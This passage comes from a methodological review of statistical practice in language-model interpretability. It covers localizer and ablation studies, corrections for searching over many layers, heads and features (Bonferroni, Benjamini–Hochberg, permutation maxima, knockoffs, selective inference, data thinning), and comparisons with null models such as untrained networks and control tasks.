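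The localizers themselves may be at fault. With only ten stories of each kind, a unit whose responses to the two kinds differ by a full standard deviation has an expected t-statistic of about 2.3. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would exceed 2.5 by chance, so uninformative units can easily outrank informative ones. With 240 stimuli of each kind, the same unit would have an expected t-statistic of about 11. The arithmetic localizer has more stimuli, but its contrast is less well controlled. Its hard problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and its easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers rather than to difficulty would also be selected. Testing on new problems of the same kind would confirm that the unit responds more to the hard ones, but wouldn't show why.

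### A larger theory of mind localizer

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed both weaknesses. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind as for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They had a language model write 1,400 new stimuli based on earlier brain-imaging experiments, 100 for each condition. In some pairs, the story is identical and only the question changes. In one story, a glitch reduces an offer in a money-sharing game, and a player rejects it. The model being tested must then say either what the player believes or how much money the player will have. The story's vocabulary can't separate the two conditions in these pairs, though the wording of the questions still might.

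They kept only significant units, up to 1% of the model. With some localizers they also used a stricter rule from brain imaging, which scores each unit by its weakest result across every pairing of a theory of mind condition with a control condition. They checked the selection by ten-fold cross-validation, choosing units on 90% of the stimuli and testing whether their activity differed between conditions in the other 10%. If there were no real difference, a localizer should pass this test in about one fold in 20. Three localizers passed in at least nine folds and two others in at least eight. The stricter versions passed in only five to seven, perhaps because each comparison had fewer stimuli.

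They then removed the units from 20 models and tested each model on 19 to 24 theory of mind and pragmatics datasets on which it had scored above chance. As a control, they removed the same number of units with t-statistics closest to zero. They therefore used held-out stimuli to check the units' responses and held-out tasks to check the effect of removing them.

Across all models and localizers, removing the selected units did slightly more damage on average than removing the control units. In the regression, theory of mind accuracy was 0.25 lower than in the intact model and 0.06 lower than after the control ablation (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). If these are log-odds, as is usual for such a regression, a model that started at 70% would lose about 5.5 percentage points without the selected units and about 4 without the control units. Most of the damage therefore came from removing any units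 at all. The figures for pragmatics were similar, at 0.30 and 0.07.

There is less evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning. The estimated loss on two general language benchmarks was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes both no loss and a loss larger than the average loss on theory of mind. The difference between the effects on pragmatics and on general language was also too uncertain to confirm. Removing the units found by two of the localizers also impaired the models' ability to keep track of where objects are, about as much as it impaired theory of mind and pragmatics. Understanding stories about false beliefs usually requires that ability too. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared social units suggestive, which seems right.

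### Units for grammatical agreement

A narrower contrast can leave fewer such alternatives. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 sentence pairs. For each phenomenon, they kept the 1% of units whose activations differed most in size between the two versions.

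The researchers divided each phenomenon's pairs in half and selected units on each half separately. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was 1.03%, close to chance. The method therefore doesn't pick the same unusual units regardless of the contrast, but the units it picks may respond to something other than grammaticality in the ungrammatical sentences.

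For the ablation test, they selected units using half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points when they ablated these units, compared with 1.7 for random units. The two halves contained different sentences but tested the same phenomenon and came from the same automatic generator, so the task itself was not held out. However, units selected on this benchmark overlapped more than expected by chance with units selected on three others, so the selection doesn't depend entirely on one generator.

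The ablation result is less robust than the overlap. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma. When the researchers removed 5% of units instead of 1%, the loss was 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones. When they replaced activations with an average instead of zero, the losses were 7.9 for selected units and 5.8 for random ones. That average was close to zero in most of the models, so the two interventions were nearly the same in those models.

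Their main finding was that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, use overlapping units. On average, a phenomenon in one agreement category shared 15% to 23% of its units with those in the other two, and 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. They also found units that respond when an unsuitable word makes a grammatical sentence odd in meaning, and these overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Agreement units do seem to have something in common, but part of it may be a response to any error in a sentence, whether of grammar or meaning.

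### Responding to a task and being needed for it

Testing the selected units on new stimuli shows whether they respond reliably to the contrast, but not whether the model needs them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured both for all 67 phenomena. If reliable units were also the important ones, ablation should have reduced accuracy more on phenomena with a larger overlap between halves, but the researchers found no significant relationship. Wu and colleagues likewise note that a neuron can fire strongly for Chinese or English without affecting the model's predictions much.

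A loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the model needs the units only for that task, as Li and Subramani's circuits made clear. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested this by removing the neurons for one task and measuring performance on many others. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer instead of using a localizer. To do this, they ran two versions of a problem with different answers, and multiplied the change in the neuron's activation by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

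Removing the neurons chosen for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5. Removing neurons chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on non-language tasks by less than half a point. Some tasks within a domain are close variants, such as the same arithmetic in different formats, which probably increases the average drop within a domain.

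Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value from the other version of the problem, and they obtained similar results when they used averages or zeros instead. The similar results answer the objection that the small effect across domains was an artifact of swapping values between versions. Two versions of an arithmetic problem have nearly the same grammar, so swapping a grammar neuron's values between them would change little even if the model needed the neuron.

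Han and colleagues' language neurons therefore look far more specific than AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units, whose removal disabled every task presented in words. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Han and colleagues removed one-tenth the share of units, took them from inside the feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream, and chose them by their estimated effect on answers instead of their response to sentences.

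## Correcting for a search over many layers and components

A researcher can also score every location on all the prompts, without splitting them, and require a higher score to report a location than they would if testing only one. This limits false positives, but the top location's score is still inflated. Conditional selective inference can also correct that score by accounting for how the data were used to select the location, but it needs stronger assumptions.

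### Familywise error and false discovery rate

Researchers must first choose which error rate to limit. The familywise error rate is the chance that the search produces at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the locations that pass, counting the share as zero if none pass. If a search flags 40 heads, limiting the false discovery rate to 5% means accepting that about two of them may be false, while limiting the familywise rate to 5% means accepting at most a 5% chance that any head is flagged wrongly.

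The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, by dividing the allowed rate equally among the tests. With 32 layers and a 5% limit, a layer passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The familywise rate can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate false-positive rates, so the limit holds however the layers are related. A correction of this kind removes the apparent response to photographs in the dead salmon's brain scan.

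Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never passes fewer locations. With 32 locations, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used Holm's procedure for eight tests of whether removing a direction from a model's activations does more damage than removing random directions.

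The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than kq/m.
4. Pass that location and every location with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the six smallest p-values among 32 layers are 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.003, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.02. At the 5% level, Bonferroni and Holm both pass two layers. Benjamini–Hochberg passes five, because 0.007 is below 5 × 0.05/32 = 0.0078, while 0.02 is above 6 × 0.05/32 = 0.0094. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A version that holds for any relationship between the tests divides the target rate q (here 5%) by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This makes it about four times stricter for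 32 layers.

The guarantee covers the list as a whole, so it doesn't hold for a single layer that a researcher picks from the list and reports alone. Real signals also make it easier for false ones to pass. If 20 layers have tiny p-values, the next layer can pass with a p-value as high as 0.033.

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) both apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across layers. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids the need for this correction by combining its evidence into a single number specified before the test.

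### The permutation test on the maximum

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when layers tend to make the same errors. A permutation test on the maximum instead measures how high the best score would be by chance in the model at hand. For the 32-layer experiment, the steps are:

1. Train and test a probe at every layer with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, and give every layer the same shuffled labels.
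3. Train and test all 32 probes again, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Pass any layer whose true score is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

The p-value for a layer, already corrected for the search, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least as high as the layer's) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Adding 1 counts the true labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero. Using the maximum across heads also reduces the number of shuffles needed. It allows p-values as low as 0.001 with 999 shuffles, whereas a Bonferroni correction of separate permutation tests for 1,024 heads needs at least 20,479 shuffles before any head can pass.

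If the 32 layers are independent and contain no signal, the best layer scores above 0.604 only 5% of the time, so the threshold should be about 0.60 instead of the uncorrected 0.56. The Bonferroni correction gives almost the same threshold because it is only slightly conservative when tests are independent.

The permutation threshold is lower when layers are related. Shuffling changes the order of the labels but not the activations for each prompt. If the probes at layers 20 and 21 give nearly the same outputs for each prompt, they will still do so with shuffled labels, and their scores will rise and fall together. The recorded maxima therefore reflect how closely the layers are related, so there is no need to estimate an effective number of tests. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.586. A layer with a true accuracy of 0.60 then passes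 about 65% of the time, compared with 45% under Bonferroni.

Shuffling the labels separately for each layer would lose this advantage, and for some claims it would also understate the risk of a false positive. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the depth at which information about a protein's pockets first appears in a model, and requires five consecutive layers to exceed their thresholds. If each layer had a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold through noise alone, five unrelated layers would all do so about three times in ten million, but five identical layers would do so 5% of the time. Separate shuffles would make the layers look unrelated, so the estimated false positive rate would be far too low. The study therefore uses the same shuffle at every layer. It also sets a separate threshold for each layer, because probes fit noise more easily at some depths than at others.

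The shuffled analysis has to repeat every choice in the real one. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) looked for signs that a language model is familiar with a name, and reported the best area under the ROC curve over all layers. One of its methods also chose between two measures of how widely activity is spread across units. For each shuffle, the researchers reran the whole analysis, including these choices. The resulting threshold was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the method and model. A single shuffle of the labels, which many papers report as a check, gave 0.62 to 0.64. Someone relying on that check would have reported a score of 0.68 as a signal, although chance could easily produce it.

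Retraining probes a thousand times often takes little compute. *Excess Separability* points out that when a linear probe's predictions depend linearly on the labels, most of the computation is the same for every shuffle. It estimates that 1,000 shuffles for a 24-layer model would take seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic probes, which are more common.

A shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. If a dataset has 20 sentences about each of 50 cities, and all the sentences about a city share a label, shuffling labels among individual sentences would give sentences about Lyon different labels. The researcher should shuffle labels between cities instead. *Layer-wise Positional Bias* shuffled labels among individual tokens, although the same words recur within a text, so its p-values may be too small.

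### A search over 1,089 locations

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the maximum test to a search over 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers. The locations included 1,024 attention heads. Robbani wanted to find where the differences between the model's representations of demographic groups match the differences between those groups' opinions in real surveys. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their survey answers and the distance between the model's activations when a prompt described each group. A location's score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Robbani computed this score at every location for six ways of dividing people, such as by age and party.

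With the groups shuffled, the best of 1,024 heads had a 5% chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the division. With the real groups, the best heads scored from 0.45 to 0.74, and all six passed the corrected test, but their scores were still inflated. For age and party, the top score fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose heads on one set of data and scored them on another. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

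The location is less certain than the p-values suggest. In 200 random splits of the religion and party data, the head that ranked first most often did so 87 times. For race and religion, Robbani calls the choice of head a lottery, although the maximum test gave p = 0.0155. A significant maximum is evidence that some head carries the information, but another head may carry it equally well.

Robbani used the same idea to test interventions. For each of 12 pairs of groups, Robbani replaced one group's activations with the other's at each layer and measured the effect on 20 survey questions. If the replacement did nothing, a pair's average effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Robbani therefore flipped the signs of the pairs' average effects in all 4,096 possible combinations, using the same flips at every layer, and recorded the largest effect each time. Flipping whole pairs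 takes into account that the 20 questions within a pair are related. The clearest effect had a corrected p-value of 0.002, but it occurred for one of the divisions that the model's activations matched least well.

### Knockoffs for learned features

Learned features present a harder search, because there are tens of thousands of them and many carry overlapping information. A method called Model-X knockoffs limits the false discovery rate by giving every feature a fake counterpart to compete with. The fakes, or knockoffs, must satisfy two conditions:

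- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- Once the real features are known, the knockoffs contain no further information about the labels.

The researcher fits one model to the real features and knockoffs together, and computes for each feature

W = importance of the feature − importance of its knockoff.

A feature that adds nothing to the others is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W above t. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which

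(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and keeps the features with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A sparse autoencoder expressed the activations at one layer as 32,768 features. Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and looked for those that help predict whether a sentence is favorable. With q set at 10%, the method kept 129 (25%) of the 512. Choosing the 512 by activation caused no circularity, because that step didn't use the sentences' labels.

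The guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the true joint distribution of the features, or a close approximation. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate normal distribution, with correlations estimated from the same sentences. Enkhbayar states that the guarantee doesn't assume the features are normally distributed, but this way of drawing knockoffs does, and the features are far from normal. One of the ten highest-ranked was active on only 5.2% of inputs. It was zero on the other 95%, while its normal knockoff would almost never be zero. Swapping the two therefore changes the joint distribution, which breaks the first condition.

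The study therefore doesn't meet the assumptions behind its 10% limit. The true rate might still be close to 10%, since the knockoffs match the features' averages and correlations. Enkhbayar could have checked by generating artificial labels from a few known features and counting how many others the method kept. The knockoffs are also random, and the paper reports only one draw, so it's unclear how many of the 129 features the method would have kept with another draw.

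Enkhbayar also goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of features represent noise or spurious correlations. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so a feature that tracks sentiment perfectly would count as useless if another feature duplicated it. Some useful features will also miss the threshold by chance.

As evidence that the method works, the paper reports that W in the kept features was 5.4 times its typical size in the rest, and that the gap between the groups was 1.79 standard deviations. These figures are circular because Enkhbayar used W to split the features into groups and then compared the groups on W. Splitting normally distributed noise into its top quarter and the rest gives a ratio of about 2 and a gap of more than 2 standard deviations. Held-out sentences would have been a better test, but the paper reports accuracy only on the sentences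 used for fitting.

### Testing a hypothesis that the data picked

The methods so far account for every location that could have won. Conditional selective inference starts from the hypothesis that the data actually picked, and adjusts its test for having been picked. The earlier example from Fithian and colleagues, in which scientists test only estimates more than one standard error from zero, shows how. For a quantity whose true value is zero, and with estimates measured in standard errors,

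chance of being tested = 0.317

chance of exceeding 1.96 in size = 0.05

chance of exceeding 1.96, given that it is tested = 0.05 / 0.317 = 0.16.

To bring the error rate among tested quantities back to 5%, the cutoff must be a value that an estimate exceeds with probability 0.05 × 0.317, or 0.016. That value is 2.41. Fithian and colleagues state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Formally, a test has to satisfy

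probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, given that the data selected it ≤ 5%.

The winning layer was selected because it scored higher than the runner-up. If the layers' errors are independent and roughly normal, the researcher can account for this selection by treating the runner-up's score as fixed and comparing the winner only with scores above it. Suppose the best layer in the 32-layer experiment scores 0.585 and the runner-up scores 0.565. A layer with no signal has a 0.8% chance of scoring at least 0.585 and a 3.3% chance of scoring at least 0.565. The conditional p-value is 0.008/0.033, or about 0.25, so there is no evidence of a signal. If the runner-up had scored only 0.53, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

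This correction can discard almost all the evidence. Suppose every layer has a strong signal, with the winner scoring 0.77 and the runner-up 0.76. The winner is clearly better than guessing, since its score is more than seven standard errors above 0.50. But the conditional p-value is about 0.12, because a guessing layer that had reached 0.76 would have a fair chance of reaching 0.77 too. Neufeld and colleagues warn that conditional intervals become extremely wide when the winner barely wins, and cite a proof that their average width is infinite. Neighboring layers in a transformer often have nearly equal scores, so the method is weakest in the situation researchers are most likely to meet.

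Neufeld and colleagues still prefer conditional guarantees to Bonferroni's. In their simulation, when the wrong candidate won, Bonferroni intervals missed its true value more often than their stated error rate, so a researcher who chose the wrong layer would also be more likely to misjudge how good it was. They accept that conditional guarantees sometimes leave almost no statistical power, and that a guarantee averaged over all outcomes may then be more realistic. The conditional method also requires an exact, written selection rule, so a researcher who picked a promising layer by looking through some plots can't use it.

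### Dividing the information within each observation

Data thinning makes a selection set and a measurement set out of every observation, instead of assigning whole observations to one set or the other. Suppose a layer's score Y is normally distributed with a known variance σ². The researcher picks a fraction e of the information to use for selection, draws random noise z with mean zero and variance e(1 − e)σ², and computes

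selection part = eY + z

measurement part = (1 − e)Y − z.

The two parts add up to Y. Their covariance is zero because the shared Y contributes e(1 − e)σ² and the noise, which enters with opposite signs, contributes −e(1 − e)σ². For normal variables, this makes the parts independent. The researcher thins the score of every layer, picks the layer with the highest selection part, and estimates its true score by dividing its measurement part by 1 − e. If the layers' errors are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations, so the researcher has to know those too.

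Thinning is useful when the individual results aren't available to split. For example, someone who has only a published table of layer scores can thin the scores if their errors and correlations are known. For a probe's accuracy score, a researcher who has the individual results gains nothing from thinning over ordinary splitting, because the two are the same procedure. Thinning a count of correct answers means randomly assigning some of the prompts to selection and the rest to measurement, and the assignment has to be the same for every layer because all the layers share the same prompts.

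Thinning also helps when a researcher groups the data before testing them. Biologists often cluster cells by the activity of their genes and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Splitting the cells into two sets doesn't work here, because the researcher has to use the held-out cells' data to assign them to clusters before testing them. An interpretability researcher would have the same problem after clustering prompts by their activations and then testing which neurons differ between the clusters.

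Neufeld and colleagues tried several methods on real cells. When all the cells were of one type, ordinary tests gave p-values that were far too small. Thinning gave p-values that were closer to correct but still slightly too small, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distribution exactly. When the cells were of two real types, ordinary tests flagged 800 of 1,000 genes and the corrected methods flagged 644 to 714, so the corrected methods still found most of the strong differences.

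Data fission doesn't require the two parts to be independent. The researcher only needs to know the distribution of the measurement part given the selection part. Data fission can therefore split some data that thinning can't, including single right-or-wrong answers. However, standard software doesn't apply, and the quantity of interest can be hard to extract from the conditional distribution.

Splitting, thinning and fission all discard any information in the selection part of the data beyond the choice itself. Data carving and randomized conditional inference recover that information. In data carving, the researcher selects using only some of the observations, while in randomized conditional inference, the researcher adds noise before selecting. Both methods then test on all the original data, conditional on the choice.

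| Method | Data for choosing | Data for measuring | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Some observations | The others | Independent observations |
| Thinning | A noisy part of each observation | The independent remainder | A known type of distribution, often with known variance |
| Fission | A noisy part of each observation | The remainder, given the first part | A usable conditional distribution |
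| Carving | Some observations | All data, given the choice | A derivation for the selection rule |
| Full conditional | All data | All data, given the choice | A derivation for the selection rule |
| Randomized conditional | All data with added noise | All data, given the choice | A derivation for the selection rule |

Neufeld and colleagues compared four of these methods (full conditional, randomized, thinning and splitting) in a simulation where an algorithm divides 200 observations into groups and the researcher estimates each group's average. All four achieved the intended 90% coverage. The full conditional method was best at finding the true groups but sometimes gave infinitely wide intervals. Thinning and splitting found the groups about equally well, but splitting occasionally left a group with no held-out observations from which to estimate its average. When the methods found the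 groups equally well, the randomized method gave narrower intervals than thinning or splitting. All the methods except splitting required the noise variance to be known.

### Selective tests of attention regions

Researchers have applied conditional inference to neural networks mainly to test regions of a single input. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network Representation-Driven Hypotheses by Selective Inference* (Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2020) tests the parts of an image that a network's internal activations highlight. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The extended method combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, marks the pixels above a fixed threshold, and tests whether the average brightness differs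 inside and outside the marked region.

An ordinary test is circular here because the model used the image's brightness to choose the region. Shiraishi and colleagues treat the image as a true picture plus normally distributed noise. They vary the difference in brightness between the two areas, hold everything else about the image fixed, and run the model repeatedly to find which versions lead it to mark the same region. They then calculate the p-value by comparing the real image only with those versions.

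Two brain scans illustrate the difference between ordinary and selective p-values. For a scan with a tumor, both p-values were 0.000. For a scan without one, the ordinary p-value was still 0.000, but the selective p-value was 0.801. On simulated images without any signal, the selective test kept the false positive rate at or below 5%. A Bonferroni correction also did this, but it detected real signals much less often than the selective test.

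*Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to time series and applies it to brain-wave recordings. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) describes a related method for medical slides, which requires researchers to fix the attention threshold in advance or take it from independent data.

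None of these tests accounts for the choice of a layer. They hold the model and the method of computing attention fixed, and the only randomness is noise in one input, whereas a claim about layers has to hold over a population of prompts. A significant result also shows only that the marked pixels differ from the rest, not that the model's answer depends on them. The same tests would be hard to apply to text because there is no natural way to add a small amount of normally distributed noise to a word.

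### Methods for layers and circuits

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a conditional method for choosing a layer or circuit. The calculation for a winning layer could be adapted, and Sood's test of whether the winner is really the best already allows for correlated errors, though it checks the ranking and doesn't correct the score. Circuits are much harder because an algorithm may keep or discard thousands of connections in turn, and a conditional test would have to account for every decision. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes multiple testing for circuits in its list of work statisticians could still do.

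In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) provide formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is localized in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well, and those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests evaluate a circuit that has already been chosen, so a researcher who has just found one would still need fresh prompts to run them on.

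Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, comes closest to covering the search itself. Asiaee gives confidence intervals for the average effect of an intervention such as patching, including intervals that remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. For a search over K components or circuits, Asiaee mainly proposes a Bonferroni correction and names methods based on the false discovery rate as the next step.

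Bonferroni costs less here than one might expect. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest of these intervals has a margin of error of at most w if the number of independent prompts is at least

ln(2K/d) / (2w²),

where d is the allowed chance of error. With w and d both at 0.05, one component chosen in advance requires 738 prompts. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small together require 1,732, and all 32,491 of its connections require 2,816. Even a correction for every possible set of heads, of which there are 2¹⁴⁴, requires only about 20,700. That would cover any circuit made of whole heads, however the researcher found it, provided that the measure of success was fixed beforehand.

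These limits are cautious, and intervals that adapt to the variance of the scores need fewer prompts. Asiaee needed 102 prompts with adaptive intervals, and 1,875 with simple ones, to establish that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small restores at least 90% of the effect on the output. Neither figure includes a correction for a search.

### Choosing a method

Splitting is usually the best choice for circuits and large groups of neurons. With the simple interval, scoring one finished circuit takes 738 fresh prompts, whereas correcting for every circuit of whole heads takes 20,700. Splitting also lets the researcher choose informally, by looking at plots or trying several algorithms, as long as the held-out prompts play no part in the choice. When a program can generate more prompts, there is little reason to use anything more complicated.

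Correcting over the full map suits a short, fixed list of candidates and a dataset too small to split. The maximum test is preferable to Bonferroni when the candidates are related. But correction can be only slightly more successful than splitting. In the earlier comparison with 200 prompts and independent layers, the corrected search succeeded 45% of the time and an even split 31%. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figures are about 65% and 63%, because related errors make it much easier to pick the right layer from half the data. The split also gives an unbiased score. Correcting over the map is still better for showing where a signal is present, rather than how strong it is in one place, because it tests every layer.

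Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when the result is a list for further study, such as 200 candidate features that someone will test by intervention. Controlling the familywise error rate is safer for a claim about one named head.

Conditional methods are worth the trouble when the data can't be divided or replaced, the selection rule is simple and recorded, and the noise is well understood. Suitable cases would include a table of layer scores from a model that is no longer available, if the table came with the correlations between layers, and clusters computed from a fixed set of examples. The randomized versions are usually better because they avoid the extremely wide intervals that occur when the selected layer or component scores only slightly higher than the next best.

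## Comparing the finding with random networks, labels and components

A score that remains significant after correction for the search is unlikely to be luck, but it may not reflect anything the model learned in training. Chance accuracy, such as 50% for two equally common classes, is the accuracy expected from a probe when the activations contain no information about the label. Even an untrained network's activations usually contain some information about the label, because they depend on the text. Researchers therefore also compare the score with a null model, a version of the system or data with the claimed effect removed.

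### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports correlations between an untrained BERT model's activations and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers deliberately did not correct these for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove them. They also trained probes on the model's activations, averaged over each sentence, and these predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing. Multiple testing doesn't explain that result. A BERT model with random weights still gives each word its own arbitrary vector, so the average over a sentence partly records which words the sentence contains. From enough labeled sentences, a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with unfavorable reviews.

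Shuffling the labels would break the link between "awful" and bad reviews, and accuracy would fall to about 50%. The untrained network could therefore correctly pass a permutation test, because its activations do predict the labels. But passing would not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment at the layer with the best score.

### What each null model removes

| Null model | What it removes | What it keeps |
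|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between activations and labels | The activations and the relations between layers |
| Control task | The link between labels and the property of interest | A simpler cue, such as which word it is |
| Random weights | Everything learned in training | The text and the architecture |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | What the layers learned | The text, the architecture and the word vectors |
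| Random rotation of the activations | The role of individual neurons | Everything an ordinary linear probe can use |
| Random components | The choice of particular components | Their number, and their layers and types if matched |

A null model is useful only if it removes the property the claim is about. For example, rotating a layer's activations is a reasonable control for a claim about single neurons, but it is useless for a claim about the whole layer, because a linear probe can undo the rotation and score as well as before. Most of these controls take little compute, since none requires retraining the model.

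*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses two null models to test probes trained to predict which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model. From layer 16 on, the probes beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.74 at layer 20 and peaked at 0.866 in later layers. But the same kind of probe scored 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question. The prompts that derailed the large model were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. The score at layer 20 was therefore far above chance but barely above what the prompts alone could explain. The researchers add that even the 14-point margin at the peak may partly come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail.

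The baseline can also differ between layers, which matters for claims about location. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a gap in probe accuracy as a sign of memorized text in Pythia-70M. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 0.5 at every depth. But in a randomly initialized copy of the model, the gap averaged 0.188 across layers, compared with 0.323 in the trained model. The random network's gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and disappeared by the last. The trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 at depth four. A gap of 0.3 would therefore be weak evidence of an effect of training in the first layer but strong evidence in the last.

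### Control tasks

Much of this practice goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who wanted to separate what a model represents from what a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. Their probes labeled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar can't help with such a task, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They defined

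selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it was so good at memorizing.

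Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. These are the linear probe's results, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Earlier studies located part-of-speech information mainly in the first layer because accuracy was higher there. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher because probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and use them as a shortcut. The second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on the control task, which shows only that words are harder to identify there, not that the layer represents parts of speech better.

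*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words, so the task hardly resembles the one it is supposed to control for.

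Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in their main results still scored higher with the true labels, so position can't account for the whole result. The average difference in area under the ROC curve was 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

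### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with null models into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null models, such as copies with new random weights. The p-value has the same formula as in a permutation test, (1 + count)/(B + 1), where the count is the number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network.

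In the December 2025 version, the researchers applied this test to the 12 layers of BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences, ten-fold cross-validation and 20 random re-initializations. Probes at every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.

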